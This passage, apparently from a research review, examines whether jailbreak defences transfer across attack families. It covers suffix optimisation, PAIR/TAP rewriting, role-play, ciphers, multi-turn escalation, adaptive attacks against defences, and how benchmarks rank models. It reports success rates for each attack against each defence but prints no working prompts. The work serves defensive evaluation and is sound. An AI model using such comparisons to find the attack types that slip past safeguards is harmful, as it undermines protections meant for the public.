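In the earlier example, four models' vulnerability to role-play was unrelated to their vulnerability to ciphers. If all four have the same output filter, which blocks nine in ten harmful answers however the request was disguised, every success rate falls by 90% and the correlation stays at zero. The filter protects against both attack families because it acts after the step at which the attacks differ.

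Changing the model itself can have the same effect. In the earlier example of refusal margins, vulnerabilities to two attack families correlated at only 0.2 when models differed mainly in how far each family lowered their refusal signal. Even then, training that raises a model's margin makes it harder to jailbreak with attacks from any family.

In the opposite case, role-play and cipher attacks might both succeed 20% of the time on one model, 40% on a second and 60% on a third, a perfect correlation. If the third model's developer then trained it to recognise popular role-play prompts, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of role-play might fall to 5% while that of ciphers stayed at 60%.

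Transfer is therefore weak evidence about how models differ, but better evidence about what attacks have in common within one model. If training a model against one attack family also reduces the success of another, both families probably depend on something the training changed.

### Training against particular attacks

Mazeika and colleagues trained one of the HarmBench models, R2D2, to resist GCG. During training, they kept a pool of suffixes, repeatedly updated them to work against the current version of the model, and taught the model to refuse anyway. R2D2 and Zephyr 7B both come from the pretrained model Mistral 7B, and Zephyr had almost no safety training, so comparing the two shows roughly what R2D2's training achieved. The figures are success rates on HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests.

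| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Transferred GCG | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts) | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Training R2D2 against suffixes stopped them from working, but TAP succeeded almost as often on R2D2 as on Zephyr. Yet across the other 28 models in HarmBench, the success rates of transferred suffixes and TAP correlate at 0.86. So models can rank in nearly the same order under two attacks even though training against one does little to stop the other.

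The comparison can't show whether human jailbreaks succeeded much less often because what R2D2 learned from suffixes transferred to role-play or because it practised refusal. R2D2 went from complying with most plain requests to refusing nearly all of them, and ordinary safety training might have protected it from old role-play prompts just as well.

TAP prompts developed against GPT-4 and reused unchanged still worked on 67% of requests to R2D2, so TAP's success doesn't come only from adapting to the target. R2D2 seems to have been weak against fluent rewritings in general. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that broad robustness may require training on several kinds of attack.

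In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of several attack strategies, generated many variations, and trained a filter on them. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 for the strategies the filter had seen and more than 15 for unfamiliar variants. Because those variants were still new versions of known strategies, the second figure is evidence that a developer can patch a known attack quickly, but not that the patch protects against an unrelated family.

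### Seen and unseen attacks

A more ambitious approach is to teach a model the basic operations that attackers use to build their prompts. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) broke 13 known jailbreak techniques down into 21 operations, such as replacing words or translating the text. They trained models to look for these operations and work out what was hidden in the request. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for proposing operations that were not on the list.

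The researchers then tested three attacks from 2024, which they called seen because the 21 operations largely cover them, and four they called unseen. On Qwen2.5 7B, the defence reduced the success rate of the seen attacks to about 1% or less and that of the unseen attacks to between 2% and 6%. Without a defence, the unseen attacks succeeded on 88% to 94% of requests.

That is a large reduction, but it is hard to interpret because an attack labelled "unseen" can be newly published and still consist of familiar parts. One of the unseen attacks, FlipAttack, reverses the text, which sounds close to "syntactic inversion", one of the paper's examples of a basic operation.

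The difference in results between seen and unseen attacks may also partly reflect how hard the attacks are to stop, rather than how far a defence generalises. ReNeLLM (seen) and FlipAttack (unseen) each succeeded about 94% of the time against the undefended model. A rival defence, which trains models to check their own reasoning for safety, reduced ReNeLLM's success rate to 7% but FlipAttack's only to 32%. Its developers had not built it around the 21 operations, so the list can't explain this gap. Perhaps the newer attacks are harder for existing defences in general.

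The seven attacks also include no optimised suffixes or many-shot prompts, so the study tests new disguises and framings more than new attack families.

### Training internal states and reasoning

Other defences target the model's internal activations rather than particular attacks. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model to disrupt its own activations when they start to lead to a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. If all jailbreaks produce similar internal states, as some evidence on refusal directions suggests, either method could stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

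In early tests, the reported success rates of attacks on some defences were below 10%, but these tests mostly used automated attacks with a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack several such defences in conversation, and the attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. This shows that the earlier figures greatly overstated the protection. It does not show that long conversations exploit a separate weakness, because people can also adapt to what they see and try repeatedly.

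Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers also described in 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. The researchers reported that the benefits extended to encoded requests and other languages when the training data contained neither. This is closer than most experiments to a test on a held-out family, because the theory of mismatched generalisation predicts that ordinary safety training will fail on obfuscated requests.

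*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results by attack. It found that open reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly but often complied anyway. The paper's explanation is that training on mathematics and coding had taught the models to go straight from understanding a problem to solving it.

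The researchers therefore added a step in between where the model states whether the request is harmful. They trained models on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with reasoning that included this step, and called the result R1-Alt. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. STAR-1 is a rival training set of the same size, based on deliberative reasoning.

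| Test | Untrained | STAR-1 | R1-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 74% | 12% | 0% |
| GCG suffixes | 72% | 7% | 2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 88% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 98% | 33% | 5% |
| WildJailbreak (based on real users' tactics) | 91% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.4% | 21% | 14% |

STAR-1's protection is uneven in much the same way as R2D2's. It stopped nearly all suffix attacks and older human-written prompts, but PAIR still succeeded on a third of requests. The two defences work very differently, and STAR-1 was not designed around suffixes, so the pattern may depend less on the training data than on how readily any model learns to refuse prompts that look odd or familiar.

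R1-Alt did better on every attack, although WildJailbreak prompts still worked on a fifth of requests. As with R2D2, the untrained model complied with most plain requests, so much of the improvement could come from learning to refuse at all. The study also didn't test ciphers or many-shot prompts. Ciphers would be a particularly useful test because they can hide the harm that the extra step is supposed to identify.

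In a test of multi-turn escalation, the attack success rate fell from 52.5% on the untrained models to 22.5% with STAR-1 and 15% with R1-Alt. The training examples were single requests, so the drop is some evidence that the training transfers to conversations. But the untrained models complied with about 70% or more of the plain requests in the main test set, so the multi-turn attack was probably not a demanding test, although the two tests used different requests.

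The results depended heavily on the proportion of harmless training examples. When half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, the 8-billion-parameter model refused fewer than 1% of harmless test requests, but the average success rate across the harmful tests was 74%, not far below the untrained model's 84%. When none were harmless, the success rate on harmful tests fell below 2%, but the model refused 85% of harmless requests. A larger set of 3,000 examples kept both rates low, with 4.7% success on harmful tests and 2.4% refusal of harmless requests.

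### Training on plain requests alone

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates transfer from the effect of ordinary refusal training by training one version of its defence only on plain harmful requests and comparing it with a version also trained on attacks. The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and learns to strengthen or weaken their output depending on the prompt.

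Obidov and colleagues trained separate versions of five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Each version was trained on 15 harmful examples and 15 harmless ones, then tested with plain requests and eight attacks. The versions trained on plain requests rejected 96.44% of harmful prompts on average.

The models rejected 71% of the same prompts without any defence, so the defence added less than that figure suggests. The next table shows attack success rates, calculated from the rejection rates and averaged over the five models. Each of the last three columns shows results for a version of the defence trained on a different kind of harmful example.

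| Test | No defence | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 42.8% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Six optimised-token attacks | 25.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.6% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 11.4% |

Training on GCG suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 8%, but training on plain requests cut it to 6%, so the first drop is not good evidence of transfer from suffixes to rewritten requests. The suffixes apparently helped against other optimised attacks and added nothing against PAIR or human-written jailbreaks.

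By contrast, the version trained on human-written jailbreaks had the best result against PAIR, at 1.5%, and did better against the optimised attacks than the version trained on plain requests. This could be real transfer, but the differences are only a few percentage points, and the 15 training examples might have been good ones by chance.

Unlike R2D2's and R1-Alt's starting models, most of these models already refused nearly all plain requests, so the improvement doesn't come only from teaching them to refuse for the first time. If adjusting a few heads on plain requests also makes attacks fail, these models probably use some of the same internal mechanisms to respond to both.

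The range of attacks is narrow, however. In the main experiment, the researchers trained on a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, and described the other six attacks as unseen. Five of those six optimise tokens, as GCG does, and one of the five is a version of GCG that searches for a suffix that works on many requests and models. Only PAIR works in a clearly different way. The experiment included no ciphers, many-shot prompts or multi-turn attacks.

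The training led to only slightly more refusals of harmless requests. On 250 harmless questions containing words that sound dangerous (last row of the table), the version trained on plain requests refused 1.7 percentage points more often than the undefended models did. On 500 ordinary instructions, the share that received a helpful answer fell from 99.1% to 98.5%.

This check matters because a defence that refuses nearly everything will appear to transfer to every attack family. After ordinary fine-tuning on 30 mixed examples, the models rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary instructions. One of them, OpenChat, answered 0.4%.

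### Filters on inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what users send and what the model writes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about which content to allow. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

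An output filter like the one in this section's first example should in theory protect against every family, but an attacker can disguise the answer as well as the request, for instance by getting the model to reply in substitute terms that look harmless out of context. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses this weakness with a classifier that judges the answer together with the preceding conversation. The paper reports that the system refused about 0.05% of production traffic.

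*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) directly compares filters in different positions, which is rare. It tests 15 defences that screen the input, alter it (for example with a safety reminder) or screen the output. Altering the input reduced attack success by only 30% at best. WildGuard, which can screen either the input or the output, reduced success by 80% as an input filter and 71% as an output filter. So screening the output isn't automatically better, even though it ignores much of the packaging around a harmful request.

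No single defence was best, and combinations did better than single defences. One combination of two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters reduced attack success by 97%. The recommended combinations also reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested with mostly new requests. Refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions rose from zero to between 1.2% and 8.0%.

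But this test used the same five attacks that Luo and Han had used to choose the combinations, so it shows that the protection carries over to new models and requests, but not whether it carries over to new attack families. They had started with 19 attacks, so they could have chosen the combinations using some categories and tested them on the rest. They also dropped attacks that assign the model a fixed character, because these did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left one fewer family in the test.

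### Two detectors that catch different attacks

A filter that needs no training makes it easier to see which attacks a particular signal can detect. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model to check each request in two ways. The first check summarises the request in a structured form, rebuilds the request from that summary alone, and looks for anything lost. A request with hidden or scrambled parts should lose something in the process. The second check asks whether the original request is harmful. The filter blocks a request if it fails either check.

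The researchers tested each check alone and then both together, with Qwen2.5 72B as the protected model. DAN prompts are role-play prompts written by people, and CodeAttack hides requests in code and similar structures.

| Defence | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% |
| Reconstruction check | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| Direct check | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

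The reconstruction check nearly eliminated CodeAttack but did nothing against role-play. A role-play prompt is usually coherent, so a summary can preserve it. The direct check did much better than the reconstruction check on PAIR but worse on CodeAttack. Whether either check appears to generalise therefore depends on which attacks the testers choose.

The checks act on the prompt before the model's answer reaches the user, so the table shows what each check can detect, not how the attacks defeat the model's own refusals. The attacks could still exploit a single weakness in the protected model rather than two separate ones.

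Yin and colleagues report that the full filter cut the average success rate of optimised attacks from 26% to zero. Most of that fall comes from one attack, a random search. Without a defence, it succeeded on 83% of requests, while the other three sets of prompts succeeded on only 7% or 8%. The result is therefore strong evidence that the filter stops this random search, but only weak evidence that it stops optimised attacks in general.

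The filter refused 1.9% of harmless requests on average. Some other defenses let few attacks through only because they blocked nearly everything. For example, SmoothLLM, which sends several altered copies of each prompt and combines the results, let through 0.4% of attacks but refused 96% of harmless requests.

The figures for rivals may be unreliable, though, because how much a rival overrefuses can depend on who set it up. In this study, Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, refused 83% of the ordinary instructions in the AlpacaEval set. Luo and Han used the same set to measure answer quality, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model lowered their score by only 4%. They used it only as an output filter and measured quality rather than refusals, but such a large gap suggests that the settings differed greatly or that something went wrong in one of the studies.

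### Attacks aimed at the defence

Many of these results come from fixed prompts that other researchers published or that an algorithm had optimised against an undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence can do better. Obidov and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR directly against models with AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests. The table gives the success rates.

| Model and attack | No defence | Defence, original test | Defence, adaptive attack |
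|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model average, GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Five-model average, PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, GCG | 41.7% | 7.2% | 28.5% |

On average, the defence still helped considerably. But on Llama 3.1, it stopped nearly all PAIR attacks in the original test and only about a quarter of the adaptive ones that would otherwise have succeeded. From the original test alone, one would conclude that training on plain requests transfers almost perfectly to PAIR on this model, but the adaptive test supports a much weaker claim.

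Yin and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Adaptive PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to their defended system, about twice the rate for ready-made PAIR prompts. A genetic algorithm succeeded on 22%, and a method that repeatedly mutates prompts succeeded on 4%. The researchers used a somewhat looser definition of success for adaptive PAIR, so the two PAIR figures are not exactly comparable.

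*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of this kind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), using attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate for existing prompts is therefore poor evidence that a defence will transfer to new attacks. A defence that can be broken this way may still have some value if it makes attacks harder, since attackers vary in skill.

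Adaptive attacks can also change which family looks hardest to stop. If researchers adapt suffixes to a defence but test ciphers only with old prompts, the defence will seem to transfer better to ciphers than to suffixes, even if it is equally weak against both. To compare families fairly, they would need to put similar effort into adapting each one.

### What a transfer claim needs

A convincing test would hold out whole families, not just individual attacks. If the training data include GCG, other suffix searches should not count as unseen. If they include a code disguise, a new code disguise tests at most generalisation within that family. Grouping attacks by how they package the request, as well as by how they search for a prompt, would catch more of the overlap between training and test attacks. The same rule applies to tuning, because an attack used to choose the best of several defences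 is no longer unseen.

The experiment also needs a version of the defence trained only on plain harmful requests, with the same number of examples. Without it, the effect of general refusal training can be mistaken for transfer between families, as could have happened with the AttentionSwitch results for GCG and PAIR. The comparison is most informative if the starting model already refuses plain harmful requests, because otherwise almost any safety training will reduce attack success in every family.

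For each held-out family, the researchers should then give attackers access to the finished defence and let them adapt, with the same budget for every version. Some of the attackers should be people working over several turns, because automated single-message attacks missed so much in 2024. The researchers could report success after different numbers of attempts to show whether the defence stops an attack or only delays it.

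Finally, attack success rates should be compared between versions that refuse harmless requests equally often. If one version refuses 2% of harmless requests and another refuses 15%, the second may resist more attacks simply because it refuses more of everything. Harmless requests written as role-play, in cipher or in long conversations would be especially useful for checking this, because a model can appear to resist an attack family by refusing any request in its format, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play.

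## Public benchmarks, red-team tests and what their rankings mean

Buyers and regulators mostly learn how well models resist jailbreaks from public tests, which often reduce many attacks to one score per model. If susceptibility is a single trait, any reasonable mix of attacks should produce much the same ranking of models. Four tests published in 2026 provide some evidence of how far this holds, although none was designed to answer the question.

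The organisations that ran the tests have different interests. MLCommons is an industry consortium. Google DeepMind staff helped write its report, and two of the eight systems it tested are Google's. Cisco sells AI security products, while FAR.AI is a safety research organisation. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models with its own attack software. None of the four reports names an outside funder.

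### The Resilience Gap

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Each system received the requests plainly and in versions rewritten by published single-message attacks. The researchers used twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge could not handle the other one. Their main measure is the Resilience Gap:

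Resilience Gap = safe responses to plain requests (%) − safe responses under attack (%)

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points, but few of the systems were close to that average. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero.

The smaller systems may look worse partly because of how the researchers prepared the attacks. They tuned each attack's settings on three models, including Qwen2.5 7B, which was also one of the three smaller systems in the test. Qwen2.5 7B also helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap, though they calculate that removing that attack would not change its grade.

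The gap also comes from the same subtraction that made Zephyr look robust in the HarmBench data, and it has the same flaw. For requests about violent crime, systems gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time without an attack and 16.7% with one. For sexual content, the rates were 20.3% and 17.7%. Violent crime therefore has the largest gap of any category and sexual content has a negative one, even though their rates under attack were nearly the same.

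Success rates varied with the type of attack. Role-play and templates averaged 35.7%, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format averaged 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. A benchmark with more role-play and fewer encodings would have reported a much larger gap between attacks and plain requests for the same systems.

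The public results don't show whether it would also have ranked them differently, because MLCommons withholds each system's results by attack category. MLCommons considers the judge too inaccurate to publish those results with reliable margins of error. Against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second figure can't hold for the whole benchmark, since a judge with that error rate would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe. The labelled responses were probably much harder to judge than most.

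### Systems that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may recognise the format of a jailbreak and refuse it, or may fail to understand the rewritten request. The judge may also have failed to decode some harmful answers. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

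If these systems refuse prompts because of their format, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play, they probably also refuse harmless requests in that format. MLCommons says it may in future test whether systems refuse because of the format or the harm.

The gap averages over all attacks, so it can be negative even when some of them succeed. Suppose a system complies with 12% of plain requests, with 35% under each of two role-play attacks and with 5% under each of nine others. Its average under attack is 10.5%, so its gap is −1.5 points, even though role-play nearly triples its rate of harmful responses.

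The choice of requests also makes negative gaps more likely. A request could enter the test only if at least two of twelve models had given an unsafe response to it without any attack. This removed the requests that every model refuses when asked plainly, on which an attack can only make a system look worse. Chance may also play a part, since a rate of 11% on 264 plain requests has a margin of error of about 4 points.

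### One message or several

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models for Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and, on average, about 470 multi-turn attacks. For eight models, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The table shows those eight and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn success rate.

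| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
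| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Both the models' vulnerability and their ranking change between single prompts and conversations. GPT-5.4 is far safer than Nova 2 Lite against single prompts but far more vulnerable in conversations. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.40.

That figure overstates the disagreement, since eight of the nine models are in the table because their two rates differ so much. The disagreement also comes almost entirely from Amazon's three models. Without them, the correlation among the other six is 0.89. Cisco's results are therefore compatible with a common ranking for most developers, with Amazon as a clear exception.

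The exception may be due to the content of the attacks rather than the number of turns, since the two sets seem to cover different topics. The single prompts include many about profanity, hate speech and specialised advice, while the conversations include categories such as murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a hidden prompt. If Amazon's models refuse requests about violence more often than requests about profanity, they would show this pattern even if long conversations had no special effect. Using the same requests in both tests would show whether the number of turns matters.

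Conley and Chang also divided the conversations into five strategies. The average success rate ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang conclude that developers need to measure each strategy separately. That may be good advice, but these gaps would be evidence against a single trait only if the models' ranking changed from one strategy to another. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had high rates under all five.

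A model's ranking also depends on its settings. In the two Grok rows, turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn rate, a larger change than the difference between many pairs of models from competing companies. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might have.

### Which attack works best on which model

The Italian institute's study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. TAP, the search through rewritings, had the highest overall success rate against all three, so the study's figures don't support its statement at one point that the strongest attack differs between them. TAP's lead over PAP, the persuasion attack, did differ. TAP succeeded twelve times as often as PAP on Fable 5, but only 1.15 times as often on Fable 5.1.

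The strongest attack changes with the subject of the request. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 15.7% of requests about crime and fraud, compared with 11.3% for TAP. Against Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.4% for TAP. The three models also have different weak subjects. TAP and PAP together broke Opus 4.8 on 21.9% of requests about exploit development and never broke either Fable model on them, while Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. For a company that deploys one of these models, the subject may matter more than the attack family.

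Part of Fable 5's lead comes from how often it did not reply. It replied to 56% of the TAP and PAP prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. The next table gives success rates for all attempts and for those that received a reply.

| Model | TAP, all attempts | TAP, replies only | PAP, all attempts | PAP, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
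| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Franco concludes that the models resist search attacks about equally well when they reply, but differ in how well they resist persuasion. But an empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, so the first and third columns are the relevant ones for someone choosing a model. The other two columns are also hard to compare across models, because each model replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 returned empty replies to exactly the prompts that would have worked, looking only at its non-empty replies would hide most of what its safeguards achieved.

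The models' ranking depends partly on how many of the five judges must call a response harmful. Fable 5 was the safest of the three models at every threshold, but the order of the other two changed. When at least four judges had to call a response harmful, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.8, at 8.2% against 5.8%. When two were enough, Opus 4.8 was marginally more vulnerable, at 9.9% against 9.8%.

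### Ranking by the cost of an attack

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ask how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They define this as a fixed attack that works on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

They built their attacks from 67 techniques, such as role-play, encodings and invented examples of earlier compliance. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. To save money, they tried each attack on a few requests and ran the full test only on the attacks that did well.

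| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes this as a spread of more than a hundredfold. The figure for the two most robust models is a lower bound, since nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. Finding no jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Both models have the same lower bound, so it can't show which is harder to break.

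The cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on more than a model's safeguards. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times as high on Gemini. The rest of the gap comes from higher spending on the Gemini tests, so a developer could improve its ranking slightly by raising its prices.

A second version of the estimate corrects for attacks that resemble each other. Ten working variants of one idea give an attacker fewer real options than ten unrelated attacks, so Timm and colleagues count them as fewer than ten. They measure resemblance by the share of techniques that two attacks have in common. In this version, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. In biology, however, all four models are at the floor, so a buyer concerned only with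 biological weapons would learn nothing from the overall ranking.

The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the cost estimate. The number of jailbreaks is less certain and probably too low, because on Grok and Gemini the automated judge missed about a quarter of the successes that people had identified. At that rate, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to record a 75% success rate.

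The test leaves out searches for optimised suffixes and attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as TAP. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Its results for Fable 5 therefore don't conflict with Franco's, in which TAP succeeded on 5% of requests. Writing new prompts for each request until some work is much easier than finding one attack that works on three quarters of them.

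Another ranking agrees at the extremes. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the security company's own index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A single trait would produce such agreement between separate tests, but this is weak evidence for one because only two models are involved and both tests may draw on the same published attacks. Large differences in how much developers invest in safeguards would also produce this agreement.

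### When the average and the worst case disagree

Even with perfect measurements, two reasonable summaries can rank the same models differently. Consider the invented success rates of three attacks on two models.

| Attack | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 5% | 30% |
| Cipher | 5% | 35% |
| Multi-turn | 80% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 31.7% |
| Worst case | 80% | 35% |

X is slightly safer on average, while Y is much safer in the worst case. X's lower average depends on how the attacks are weighted, and here each counts for a third. If role-play and ciphers are weighted equally, X has the lower average only when multi-turn attacks have less than about 35% of the total weight.

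Now suppose the testers add a second multi-turn attack that works almost exactly like the first and has the same success rates, 80% and 30%. The average for X rises to 42.5% and Y's falls to 31.25%. Y is now clearly safer on average, although neither model has changed and the testers have learned nothing new about them.

One remedy is to average within each family first and then across families, which restores the original 30% and 31.7%. But the result then depends on how testers group the attacks. Those who treat the two multi-turn attacks as separate families would get the second result again. The leaderboard's cost formula corrects for overlapping techniques without using fixed families, though two attacks can share techniques and still succeed for different reasons.

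If model X had a lower attack success rate than model Y under every attack, X would rank as safer under any set of weights and in the worst case. Such clear-cut comparisons would be common if susceptibility were a strong single trait. In Franco's results, Opus 4.8 is safer than Fable 5.1 under both TAP and PAP, so it leads on both summaries, by 2.4 points on average but only 0.2 points in the worst case.

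### Attacks that break the same requests

Someone who can try several attacks cares about the chance that at least one works, and the separate success rates don't determine it. Suppose five attacks each break 10% of requests. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one breaks a given request is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

When five attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, the chance that at least one of them works on a given request is 10% if they all succeed on the same requests, and 50% if no two succeed on the same request. A table that reports 10% for every attack is compatible with either case, or anything in between. To tell these cases apart, testers have to record which requests each attack broke, as they would to calculate union coverage.

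In the previous example, at least one of the original three attacks could succeed on between 80% and 90% of requests to X, and between 35% and 95% of requests to Y. Y could therefore be much safer than X against a persistent attacker, or slightly less safe.

A model can rank as safer than another against every individual attack but less safe against an attacker who tries them all, depending on how much the attacks overlap in the requests they break. Suppose each of five attacks breaks the same 20% of requests to model A, but a different 10% of requests to model B. Model B is safer against each attack, but an attacker who tries all five breaks 50% of requests to model B and only 20% to model A. This could happen even if susceptibility were a single trait, because such a trait would describe differences between models, while the overlap depends on which requests each attack breaks within one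 model.

### Choosing a score for a decision

| Score | What it estimates | Decision it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Success rate for a given mix of attacks | Forecasting how much misuse a product will face | Changes with the mix |
| Worst case | Success rate of the strongest attack tested | Deciding what to fix before release | Rests on one result |
| Any-attack | Share of requests that at least one attack breaks | Judging the risk from a persistent attacker | Rises with every attack added |
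| Cost | Spending needed to find a working attack | Judging which attackers the safeguards will deter | Depends on prices, tools and methods of search |

The mean across attacks suits a company that can weight each attack by how often it expects to face it. A public benchmark can't provide those weights for a particular company.

A worst-case score is appropriate when a single working method could do serious damage, but it is sensitive to chance. If ten attacks all have a true success rate of 10% and testers try each on 50 requests, the highest measured rate will typically be around 17%. Testers should therefore retest the attack with the highest measured rate on new requests before using its success rate to compare models.

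Governments sometimes act on a model's worst-case result. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers demonstrated a jailbreak (F5, 2026). The jailbroken model identified a few known software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak that does not work across many requests does not justify recalling a model. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after the problem had been addressed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak. The dispute was partly about which score should count, because a single narrow success is enough to fail a model on a worst-case standard but hardly affects a cost-based score.

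Any-attack scores are useful for comparing models only while some requests remain unbroken. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it has tested. A score that records only whether some attack works would fail all of those systems, so it could not rank them. He also reports that the attacks have become much harder to find, an improvement that a measure of cost or effort can record.

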